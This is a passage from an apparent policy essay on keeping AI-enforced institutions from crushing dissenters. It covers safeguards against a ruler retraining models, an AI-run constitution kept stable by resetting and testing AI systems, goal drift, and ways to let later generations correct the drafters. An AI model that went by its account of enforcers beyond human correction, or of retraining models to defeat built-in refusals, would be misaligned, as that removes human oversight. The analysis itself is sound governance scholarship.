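| Safeguard | If the ruler changes the law | If the ruler retrains the model |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | It obeys the new law unless a court strikes it down | Fails |
| Built-in refusals | Hold until the law makes developers remove them | Fails |
| Several approvals | Fail if the law names new signers | Hold if the drone's hardware checks the signatures |
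| Several suppliers | Fail if the law requires a single supplier | The ruler has to retrain every supplier's model |
| Outside audits | Fail if the law ends them | Can expose the change but not reverse it |

Retraining the model defeats both of its built-in safeguards. The obvious response is to treat changing the model as a coercive act. Police and military hardware would run only models signed by at least three of the same five people, so a ruler would need three of them to install an obedient replacement. This still depends on whoever makes the hardware, and a ruler with enough time could build new drones without the signature check. But building them would take months and many people would notice, which would give courts and opponents a chance to act while they still have some power.

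### A constitution that AI enforces indefinitely

All these safeguards need people to keep maintaining them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes something much stronger: an institution, run by AI, that follows a chosen set of rules for millions of years and plausibly trillions. The argument is about what would be feasible once AI can do any task as well and as cheaply as a person. It would work like this:

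1. The founders store their rules in a mind. A text leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a new dilemma. An AI system could spend years discussing unusual cases with the founders before they saved it. Copies in many places would survive local disasters and correct one another. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of getting one digit wrong, a majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 times.
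2. When a hard case comes up, the institution restarts the saved mind and tells it only what it needs to judge the case. Several copies hear the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions, so that the order is less likely to decide the outcome.
3. Systems that do everyday work have to learn, and learning might change their goals. The institution therefore resets them often, tests them in simulated crises and has less experienced copies supervise them.
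4. AI also does the work of soldiers, police and power stations, so no strike or mutiny can stop the institution. It watches for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, or leaving to build a rival power beyond its reach.

Forethought compares the second step to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing and defending the rules than about building AI systems whose goals match those rules and never drift. They think this problem is easier for the institution than for AI companies, because the institution needs only human-level AI and has no competitors rushing it. If people deploy advanced AI widely before solving the problem, they expect misaligned systems to end up in charge. Some of the methods, such as constantly resetting and testing AI systems, might also be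 a moral catastrophe if those systems can suffer.

AI enforcement could appeal to dissenters because their guarantees wouldn't depend on anyone's continued support. If the rules protected private communication, a funded right to leave and a hearing for petitions, a ruler who tried to silence a sect of twenty would face the same resistance as one who attacked half the population. The enforcers might also tolerate dissent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution with truly stable AI supporters has little reason to censor people who can't threaten it.

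They make one exception, for systems that might stay stable only if they never encountered certain arguments. A cautious institution could then stop people from developing those arguments and, in the extreme case, halt philosophy altogether. This should worry any moral reformer, because a dissenting minority hopes to find arguments that can change a careful mind.

The other danger is that the rules themselves may be unjust. Madison owned slaves, and the Constitution of 1787 required the return of people who escaped slavery. It also forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the slave trade. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment to protect slavery in the states from all later amendments, but the Civil War began before enough states had ratified it. An AI system with overwhelming force would have faithfully enforced such terms, and no war could have ended them.

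### Letting later generations correct the drafters

Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. But the founders still have to decide who votes, and people enslaved in the United States in 1787 had no vote. Designers can leave room for correction in several ways, but each can also hurt dissenters.

Jefferson wrote to Madison in 1789 that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He took the figure from mortality tables, which suggested most adults alive at any moment would be dead within that time. Madison replied that such deadlines would create uncertainty and violent struggles over property. Forethought nonetheless recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless someone reauthorizes them.

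Expiry also gives a majority regular chances to drop a protection. If protections come up for renewal every 19 years, and each renewal carries a 5% risk of that, a protection has only about a 60% chance of lasting 190 years. It makes more sense for protections to continue and for powers to expire, as with a yearly vote on police robots. The protections still need an enforcer, so an assembly should have to appoint a new one before the old one shuts down.

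Forethought also suggests measuring the term in computation, since AI could pack a century of change into a few years. If computing doubles every year, a law set to expire after twenty years' worth of computing at today's rate would end during the fifth year. This would keep pace with AI-driven change but might leave human dissenters too little time to organize before the vote. Data center owners could also bring the deadline forward. A safer rule would require a review when either the calendar or the computing limit is reached, and would always give people at least a year's notice.

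Expiry dates can help reduce the strongest party's power when that party needs partners, as happened with Intelsat's interim agreements. The American share of the votes started at about 61%, and the permanent agreements capped any member's share at 40%. If the United States had not needed partners, it could have refused to renegotiate.

Amendment rules let people correct an error without waiting for a deadline. A low threshold lets the current majority remove minority protections, but a high one makes old mistakes hard to fix. One compromise is to make protections easier to add than to remove. For instance, a simple majority might extend the rules to digital minds, while reversing that extension would take three-quarters. But people disagree about what counts as a protection. In the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, the US Supreme Court held that banning slavery in the western territories violated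 slaveholders' property rights. The compromise should therefore cover only a short list of rights, such as speaking, meeting, leaving and petitioning, and exclude any right to own other beings.

Minority vetoes have a worse record. John C. Calhoun, the best-known American advocate of giving each major interest a veto, wanted to protect slaveholders. A single deputy in Poland's old parliament could block all its legislation, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so. Vetoes also don't suit very small groups. If 10,000 groups each had one, and each had a 0.1% chance of using it unreasonably against a given law, almost no law would pass.

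A narrower veto could build on the idea of automatically suspending laws that restrict dissent. If a group objected to a measure that limited its own ability to speak, meet or leave, its objection would delay the measure for two years while a citizens' assembly heard the case.

Of these remedies, I expect the most from permanently protecting that short list and setting expiry dates for nearly everything else. Vetoes and amendment rules can cover the cases in between. The list may contain errors, but they would be less dangerous than errors in a complete moral code, because people who can speak, meet and leave can still campaign against whatever else the drafters got wrong. Animals and digital minds would still depend on others to campaign for them.

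### Who would install it

An order can become permanent in steps, without a single decision to make it so. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution might start by making itself stable for a few decades and then extend that to a few centuries as its methods improve. Leaders could have ordinary reasons to begin, such as surviving the rapid changes that AI brings. Designers should be wary of any extension that a government describes as purely technical.

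A leading state with working courts could install a limited version now by requiring government AI agents to follow the law and giving several branches control of them. Its politicians might agree because each party expects to be in opposition one day. An unchecked ruler would lack that motive. Ten people who share power have reason to fear one another, so they might build an enforcer to stop any of them from turning on the rest. Like the barons behind Magna Carta, they would mainly protect themselves. Dissenters would benefit only if the ten wrote general rules, perhaps because each worried about becoming a dissenter.

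Rival states have the best reason to use AI to enforce agreements, because it would let them trust one another's promises. Forethought describes treaties under which both sides build their military and police AI to uphold the agreed terms, and each can inspect the other's systems. This could spare them a war or an arms race. Such a treaty would protect dissenters only if someone bargained for that protection.

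In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted language on human rights partly because it wanted recognition of Europe's postwar borders. The next year, Soviet dissidents set up a group in Moscow to report violations. The authorities arrested many of its members, and it had disbanded by 1982. An AI enforcer could have protected the dissidents, but Soviet leaders probably would not have signed the human rights terms if they had expected anyone to enforce them.
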